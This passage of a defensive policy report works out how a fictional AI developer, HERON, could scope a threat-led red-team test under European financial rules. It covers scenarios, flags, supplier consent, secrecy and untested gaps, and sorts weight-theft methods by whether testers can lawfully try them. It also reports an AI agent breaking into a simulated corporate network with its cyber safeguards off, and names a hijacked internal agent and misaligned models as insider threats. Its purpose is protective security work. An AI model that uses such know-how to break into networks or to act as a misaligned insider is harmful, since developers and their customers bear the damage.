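| Training sabotage | A state that wants to delay or corrupt HERON's next model | Training | Integrity | Code, checkpoint |
| Extortion | A criminal group that threatens to shut down the service | Serving | Availability | Withdrawal |
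| Secrets theft | A competitor working with an insider | Research | Confidentiality | Boundary, planted note |
| Service attack | A hostile state that redirects customers' requests, then withdraws the models | Serving | Integrity, authenticity, availability | Substitution, withdrawal |
| Hijacked agent | A fictional attacker who takes over an internal AI agent | Research | Confidentiality, integrity | Planted note, code |

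The hijacked agent scenario is the only one that is not threat-led. The service attack compromises integrity because the attacker changes the settings that determine which model answers a customer.

### Choosing three, and what goes untried

Suppose HERON chooses weight theft, training sabotage and the service attack. All three are threat-led, and together they cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. They give the testers a reason to try every flag except the planted note, seven of the eight. However, none of them targets research. If HERON were a bank, the authority would have to state in the attestation that research was in scope but the test did not cover it.

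HERON might prefer to concentrate on theft and replace the training sabotage scenario with one on secrets theft. The testers would then try six flags, leaving out the code and checkpoint flags, and no scenario would target training.

| Scenarios | Flags tried | Flags untried | Function not targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft, training sabotage, service attack | 7 | Planted note | Research |
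| Weight theft, secrets theft, service attack | 6 | Code, checkpoint | Training |
| All four of these scenarios | 8 | None | None |

It is unclear whether the theft-heavy choice would satisfy the European rules, because the service attack would have to count as both the integrity and the availability scenario. For each kind of loss, the European Commission asks for one scenario that "includes but is not limited to" that loss, which does not settle whether a single scenario can meet two requirements. Choosing weight theft, secrets theft and training sabotage would clearly break the rules, since none of them involves a loss of availability.

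With only three scenarios, the first choice, which keeps training sabotage, is better than concentrating on theft. If HERON drops training sabotage, nothing tests whether an intruder could corrupt a model during training or get an unapproved program through the build pipeline. The weight theft scenario already tests the identity provider, which also protects research secrets. There is a reasonable argument for concentrating on theft, because HERON cannot recall stolen weights but can restore a service within hours or days.

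Counting flags can also mislead. The service attack covers one more flag than extortion, but a criminal group may be a more serious threat to HERON than a state that wants to disrupt its customers. The Commission wants scenarios based on the attackers with the highest threat severity scores. If the intelligence provider scored the criminal group higher, HERON should choose extortion and accept that the substitution flag would also go untried.

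Four scenarios would cover everything, and the rules set no maximum, but time is the main difficulty. If the testers ran four scenarios one after another in the minimum 12 weeks, each would get three weeks, and the transfer flag alone needs at least two weeks once the testers are inside the weight store. Extending the test to 16 weeks would give each scenario four weeks. The Commission also lets testers run scenarios at the same time, but defenders who noticed one attack might become more alert to the others.

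The ECB suggests considering how much "noise" each scenario will make, since this can affect the order of the scenarios. HERON could start with the quiet theft of weights and finish with the service attack.

If HERON could run only three scenarios, it could try the planted note in the closure phase, when testers and defenders work together on things the covert test could not cover. That would show whether the document store's permissions worked, but not whether the defenders would notice a thief, because by then they would know about the test.

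### Permission to test rented systems

Five of HERON's eight flags are on systems that other companies provide. HERON can let testers attack its own accounts on those systems if its contracts allow it, but it cannot authorise an attack on cloud company A's staff, management network or other customers' data.

Banks have the same problem. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the large banks the ECB supervises, a bank should consider including a provider's infrastructure, processes and staff in the test, depending on how far they support the bank's systems or could harm them. For HERON's training cluster, the provider's infrastructure would include the management controllers, which company A probably operates.

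The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) advises the control team's leader to talk early to a trusted contact at the provider and discuss the test confidentially with its senior management. A few of the provider's staff can join the control team, but the tested organisation stays accountable for the test. If nobody at company A knows about the test, its security staff might mistake the testers for criminals and shut down the cluster or call the police.

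This cooperation has drawbacks for a developer. Some cloud companies also build AI models, so HERON might not want company A to read the whole scope document. It could show company A only the entries for the machines it rents from that company. HERON also has four outside providers, and the ECB recommends limiting the number of parties because a large group is difficult to coordinate. HERON might seek full cooperation from the two cloud companies and test only its own accounts at the two software companies.

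European rules also allow a pooled test, in which several financial firms test a provider they share. At least one scenario must then include the provider's own systems. The ECB would use a pooled test only in exceptional cases, if the bank proposes it and the provider is willing. Two AI developers that rent from the same cloud company could copy the idea and share the expense. But they would have to use the same testers, who would learn about weaknesses at two competitors.

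If company A refused permission, HERON could still set the checkpoint flag, but the testers would have to reach it through HERON's own accounts and machines. The test would provide no evidence about an attack through company A's staff or management network. HERON should record the refusal in the scope document so nobody later assumes the whole cluster was open to testing.

### Keeping the scope document secret

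HERON's scope document could save a spy months of work, because it shows where HERON keeps its best models, which suppliers might offer a way in, and what HERON is most worried about losing.

In finance, the main way to protect such papers is to limit who sees them. The European Commission restricts information about a test to the control team, the management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority, each on a need-to-know basis. The bank must tell the authority in advance which email encryption, online data rooms and messaging services it will use. Later, the test managers can ask the bank to keep sensitive information out of the test reports. The ECB wants the control team to be as small as possible and its members to sign non-disclosure agreements.

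Some of these rules exist mainly to keep the defenders from learning of the test, but they also help protect the scope document from theft. The document can still reach many people. If authorities in other EU countries observe a test, the lead authority must give them the document. For the banks it supervises, the ECB also has the test manager consult the bank's regular supervisors before approving the scope.

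A code name would protect an AI developer's identity less well than a bank's, because there are many banks but only a few frontier AI developers. The list of countries and suppliers might be enough to identify HERON. HERON could use codewords for systems and suppliers, as with research compartments. Whoever approved the scope would need the key to the codewords, but could read it at HERON's offices without taking a copy.

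Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consider a similar problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts about the risks of letting outsiders evaluate AI models and found no shared international standard for such access. The most extensive of their three access levels includes documents about the developer's security architecture, which would overlap with HERON's scope document.

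The paper rates the risk of accidental exposure as high when outsiders hold evaluation data and results. It also warns that a developer's threat models could help attackers choose targets. In one of its examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues pay more attention to access that continues after it is needed than the financial rules do. They describe access to computing infrastructure as the "hardest to detect and revoke". Their recommended controls include automatically expiring credentials, hardware security keys, and a check of outsiders' own security before they receive access. HERON could apply all three to everyone who opens its scope document, including the testers.

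The paper covers people who evaluate models, not teams that attack a company's network, and it excludes government regulators. Its ratings are expert judgements and are presented as indicative. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. But the recommended controls are standard security practice, so they do not depend much on the ratings.

### Who can narrow the scope

HERON's control team could make the test easier by leaving out a function, missing a system, writing an undemanding flag or choosing scenarios that avoid a weak spot. It could also do so by refusing a request from the testers to go beyond the agreed scope.

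The people making these choices may have a personal interest in the result. The ECB suggests including a senior executive on the control team, such as the chief information security officer, whose defences the testers will attack. A bank can hire an outsider to lead the team, as long as that person does not work for the testers or the intelligence provider.

A scope can be narrow for legitimate reasons. Some systems are too fragile to test safely, and every extra function costs money. The control team may also be short of time. The ECB expects the team's leader to spend four to eight hours a week on the test during a 24-week preparation phase. That is at most 192 hours for setting the scope, assessing the risks and hiring the providers.

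For large banks, the ECB has the test manager approve the scope document. An approver can mostly tell from the document alone whether it is complete. HERON's scope document gives a reason for every function, and a provider, a jurisdiction and at least one flag for every system. To judge whether the test will be effective, the approver has to know the developer. For example, to assess whether billing should be excluded, the approver would have to ask what happens to a customer whose account is marked unpaid. Approval does not certify that the systems are secure or that the flags will be hard to reach.

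The authority must also approve the intelligence report, which gives it a second chance to object if the selected scenarios avoid an important function. The European Commission requires the bank to send the authority a summary after the test that explains why functions were included or excluded and lists the flags the testers did and did not capture. The authority can therefore see much more than someone who reads only the attestation.

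If a bank's test does not meet the requirements, the ECB can withhold the attestation or make the bank repeat the test. No authority has that power over an AI developer that tests itself voluntarily. HERON could give an outside reviewer some of that power by contract, including the right to add a function or a flag before the test starts and to publish an objection if HERON refuses. The reviewer would need access to HERON's engineers as well as its documents.

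## What the scope would leave untested

Testers could try all eight flags in HERON's scope and still leave large gaps, because they have to obey the law and have much less time and labour than a foreign intelligence agency. HERON also creates gaps, because each decision about what to test leaves something else out.

### Attacks a lawful test can include

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 methods of stealing model weights, in nine categories. The table sorts them by what testers could lawfully do. The sorting is a judgement based on the European rules, not a published classification. To "approximate" a method means to carry out a safe or partial version of it.

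| Category | Testers can carry out | Testers can only approximate | Testers cannot attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting known flaws, or finding a new one | Drawing on a large stock of secret flaws | |
| Compromising credentials | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, using exposed ones, expanding their access | | |
| Undermining the access control system | Exploiting flaws in its encryption, login checks or code | Using secret keys that undermine it | Planting a backdoor in a product or standard |
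| Bypassing the main security system | Exploiting configuration mistakes, less secure copies and weaker ways to log in | | |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting flaws in AI software, or making a model run code | Tampering with suppliers' AI software, or copying a model through queries | |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | | Reaching isolated networks, reading stray signals, eavesdropping on HERON's own lines | Tapping public communications networks |
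| Physical access | Entering buildings, evading door controls, leaving harmless devices | Reaching devices kept elsewhere, or opening tamper-resistant hardware | Armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain | | Attacking through a supplier's services, code or staff, with its consent | Putting real implants in equipment before delivery |
| Human intelligence | | Getting a tester hired, or misusing access that HERON has approved | Bribery, extortion, pressure on the whole organisation |

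Leg-ups do not count as approximations. If the control team gives the testers an employee's password, the test shows what an intruder could do with it, but not whether a blackmailer could have got it from the employee.

Testers can carry out most ordinary hacking. The European Commission requires external testers to be able to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Some physical attacks are also easy to include. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and testers could leave one in a HERON meeting room to see whether anyone plugs it in.

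HERON cannot consent on behalf of others. It can let testers listen to traffic on its own network, but it cannot let them tap a telephone company's cables or search an employee's home. A supplier can agree to an attack through its systems, but no responsible supplier would ship sabotaged chips to a customer whose staff outside the test did not know about them.

Other attacks are too dangerous to simulate. Guards might shoot at testers who staged an armed break-in. A fake threat against an employee's family would frighten the employee as much as a real one, and explaining afterwards that it was a test would not undo the harm. The ECB's guidance already rules out threats and bribes.

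Approximating an attack can leave out the hardest part. A tester might check HERON's background screening by applying for a job under a false identity, but recruitment can take longer than the test, and a real planted employee could spend years earning colleagues' trust. Specialists could measure in a laboratory whether a server's power use or radio signals reveal what it is calculating, but they would not learn whether a spy could set up the same equipment near HERON's building unnoticed.

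### Where the experts disagree

The experts RAND consulted in 2024 agreed most about the attacks that are easiest to test. Their views on feasibility varied little for the first four categories in the table and widely for the last four. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. They also disagreed more about attackers at OC4 and OC5 than about weaker ones. A threat-led test would therefore provide the least evidence where the experts were most divided or uncertain.

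Physical security is one example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts with cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether soundproofing, rooms shielded against stray electronic signals and other advanced physical measures were necessary or worth the money. Most experts from the intelligence community considered these measures essential for defending against states.

The two groups may have seen different evidence. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public, so anyone who relies on published cases will tend to underestimate such attacks. But outsiders cannot check claims based on secret cases, and former intelligence officers may overrate methods they know well.

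A developer that wants to withstand leading states should give more weight to the intelligence experts, because they are more likely to have seen such operations. HERON could first measure how far signals from its most sensitive machines travel, then decide which rooms need protection, instead of shielding every building at once.

### How much effort a test can match

The European Commission requires an external test team to have at least a manager and two other testers. Over the minimum 12 weeks, three people work 36 person-weeks, or about 0.7 person-years.

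The table compares this with RAND's attacker scale, treating OC3's "several months" as four months. The larger test is hypothetical.

| Operation | People | Duration | Labour in person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum European test | 3 | 12 weeks | 0.7 |
| Larger test | 8 | 16 weeks | 2.5 |
| OC3 | 10 | 4 months | 3.3 |
| OC4 | 100 | 1 year | 100 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | 1,000 for each year |

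An OC4 operation can therefore involve more than 140 times as much labour as a minimum test, and an OC5 operation more than 1,400 times as much for each year it lasts. These are rough upper limits, because RAND's classes also include less capable operations. A minimum test still resembles the work of a small criminal group much more than that of a state.

One reply is that leg-ups save time. The European Commission's definition expressly allows them when testers lack time or resources. The head start that Gekker and colleagues propose for imitating an OC5 attacker would save even more time. A team that begins inside the network does not have to spend months getting in.

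Leg-ups narrow the gap between a test and a full OC4 operation, but they do not close it. Even if they replaced 90% of the work in such an operation, the remaining 10 person-years would be about 14 times the labour in a minimum test. Leg-ups also cannot supply an attack method that only a state has invented.

A large bank's test may need to run longer than the 12-week minimum, because the European Commission requires the length to be proportionate to the test's scope and complexity. But even the larger test in the table has only one fortieth of the labour of a full OC4 operation. Gekker and colleagues warn that organisations often give red teams too few resources or too little freedom, and that such exercises can create a false sense of security. HERON could set a minimum number of person-years in its contract with the testers and publish that figure with the result.

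### AI agents as extra labour

The third reply is that AI agents could let the testers do much more work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, provides strong evidence for this. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in.

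Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra attack run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. At that speed, one agent could make about 380 attempts in 12 weeks for roughly $19,000. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

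The task was easier than a threat-led test would be. Thesis9 explains that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result shows that the models can find their own way through a well-protected network, but not that they can do so without being noticed. HERON's testers would have to avoid detection by its defenders, and hundreds of quick attempts might set off many alarms.

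Testers who used such agents at HERON would also need a version of the model that would attack a live network. They would have to keep it out of systems outside the scope, including other companies' machines. If the model ran on a competitor's servers, they would be sending that competitor details of HERON's weaknesses.

Attackers can use agents too, so the testers might not catch up at all. A state with the same model and more computing power could make many more attempts. But extra people should matter less in digital attacks as agents do more of the work. A small team with good agents could then imitate the digital part of a state's operation better than the figures in the table indicate. Agents would do little, though, to help the team place an employee at HERON or tamper with a chip in a factory.

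### Gaps that the scope creates

HERON excluded billing, and its first choice of three scenarios did not target research, so the test would cover neither function.

A bank's attestation discloses only some of these gaps. Under the European Commission's rules, it must list any function in scope that the test missed, give the length of the active phase and state whether the bank used its own staff as testers. It need not cover functions outside the scope. The bank's summary report to the authority discloses more.

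| What happened at HERON | Would the attestation have to disclose it? | Would the summary report have to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| HERON excluded billing | No | Yes, with the reason |
| No scenario targeted research | Yes | The selected scenarios would show it |
| Testers tried the checkpoint flag and failed | No | Yes |
| Nobody tried the planted note | No | It would presumably count as "non-captured" |

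The last two rows show a weakness in the summary report. The regulation requires the report to include "captured and non-captured flags" but not to separate failed attempts from flags nobody tried. A reader could often work out the difference from the list of attack paths, but HERON should instead give each flag one of three labels: captured, attempted but not captured, or not attempted. It should also publish the names of excluded functions unless the names would help an attacker.

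The attestation can also make coverage look better than it was. It deals with whole functions, so if the testers tried the code flag but ran out of time for the checkpoint flag, HERON could still describe training as tested.

Testers look for a route to their flags, so they would find an intruder who was already inside the network only by chance. RAND writes that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network, go undiscovered for years. An intruder reading the control team's messages could learn which weaknesses the testers had found but HERON had not yet repaired.

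Twelve weeks is also too short to catch some leaks. The transfer flag lets HERON estimate how long a slow theft of weights would take, but it does not show whether someone has spent the past two years copying small amounts of data or giving away secrets in conversation.

The result also goes out of date, since HERON might add a training cluster, change cloud providers or give its internal agents new permissions soon after the test ends. A scope built around human attackers leaves out the developer's own models, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as a distinct insider threat when misaligned or compromised.

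### What an uncaptured flag shows

If testers try a flag and fail, HERON has some reason to be more confident in its defences. How much more depends on how likely the testers would have been to succeed if the defences were weak.

The probabilities in this example are invented. Before the test, HERON thinks there is a 20% chance that its defences would stop a leading state. If the defences would stop a state, the testers have a 5% chance of capturing the flag, perhaps through luck or an unusually helpful leg-up. If not, the testers have a 30% chance, which is fairly low because they are much weaker than a state.

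The testers can fail in two ways:

- The defences would stop a state, and the testers fail: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19.
- The defences would not stop a state, but the testers fail anyway: 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56.

Given that the testers failed, the chance that the defences are good enough is 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.56), or about 25%. The failed attack has raised HERON's confidence by only five percentage points.

If the testers capture the flag, the same method gives 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.24), or 4%. A capture is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. If nobody tries to capture the flag, the estimate stays at 20%.

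The table repeats the calculation with different assumptions. All the probabilities are invented.

| Question | Confidence before the test | Chance of capture if defences are good enough | Chance of capture if they are not | Confidence after no capture | Confidence after capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the defences stop a leading state? | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% | 4% |
| The same question, with generous leg-ups | 20% | 10% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
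| Would the defences stop a criminal group? | 50% | 10% | 80% | 82% | 11% |

A failed attack is more informative when the testers had generous leg-ups, because testers with more help are more likely to exploit weak defences. The test gives the most reassurance about criminals, because they are the attackers the testers most closely resemble. HERON could therefore report the same failed attack as good evidence that a criminal group would fail but weak evidence that a state would.

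Repeating the test would help, but slowly. Under the first set of assumptions, five independent tests without a capture would raise HERON's confidence from 20% to about 54%. At one test every three years, the fifth would come 12 years after the first. The tests would not be fully independent, since every team would have to avoid bribery, extortion and real implants.

### Other evidence that could fill the gaps

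HERON would need other kinds of evidence for attacks its testers could not imitate. For each main gap, the table lists a possible source of evidence and that source's main limitation.

| Gap | Possible evidence | Chief limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded functions and untried flags | Design and code review, ordinary penetration tests | Designs may not match the live systems |
| Bribery, extortion and planted employees | Background checks, repeated vetting, monitoring of sensitive access | A well-prepared agent may pass |
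| Supply-chain implants | Component inspection, supplier assessment | Inspectors may miss a change inside a chip |
| Stray signals and eavesdropping | Laboratory measurements, building inspections | A state may have better equipment |
| Armed entry | Review of guards and barriers, discussion exercises with police | Nobody knows how people would act in a real attack |
| Intruders already inside | Searches of old records, inspection of sensitive machines | Intruders may have erased their traces |
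| Changes after the test | Continuous checks, repeated flags | Routine checks may miss new methods |
| States with far more labour | Government-led testing | The developer has to trust the government |

**Design review** is most useful for defences that should work however many people attack them. If hardware caps the data leaving a weight store, engineers can check that every connection passes through that hardware. More attackers would not make the permitted connection any faster. But the review depends on accurate plans, and someone may have added an unrecorded connection during a repair. Testers might find that connection, so HERON needs evidence from both design review and testing. Gekker and colleagues likewise want auditors to check what an organisation has built as well as its documents.

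**Hardware inspection** partly covers attacks that begin before equipment arrives. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for counterfeit detection, physical inspection and checks for tampering. They also want developers to assess suppliers continuously and buy from a range of them where feasible. HERON could test its inspectors by secretly adding a harmless altered part to a delivery. If the inspectors found it, that would show they could spot that part, but not that they could spot a state laboratory's best work.

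**Personnel checks** address the human attacks that testers cannot ethically attempt. Gekker and colleagues recommend looking at employees' foreign contacts and their finances, which can make them vulnerable to bribery. They also recommend repeating the checks when someone gains more sensitive access. The SL5 draft has five levels of vetting, with verified interviews of employees and their referees at the top two.

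Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private companies can vet people well enough to withstand leading states without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that even their ISL4 defences leave planted employees difficult to detect. HERON should therefore also limit what any one employee can reach, which its boundary flag partly measures.

HERON could look for hidden intruders by searching its past network records and checking sensitive machines for unexplained changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation at ISL4, because irregularities may be noticed when the usual person is away. These measures are already used to prevent fraud, and they cost much less than a shielded building.

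To account for changes after a test, Gekker and colleagues propose continuously checking that security controls still work. They point to American nuclear power stations, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at each operating reactor site. HERON could also repeat the relevant flags whenever it opened a training cluster or changed its login system. It would need new stand-in files, because the defenders would have learned about the old ones after the first test.

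The gap in labour and secret methods is the hardest to fill. Gekker and colleagues argue that a government red team with concrete intelligence could give a better assessment than a commercial one. Such a team might know which methods a hostile state is using now, although it would still have to obey the law. The test would also show government hackers the developer's defences in detail. RAND warns that securing weights is much harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. In such a country, the government running the test could also be one of the developer's most likely attackers.
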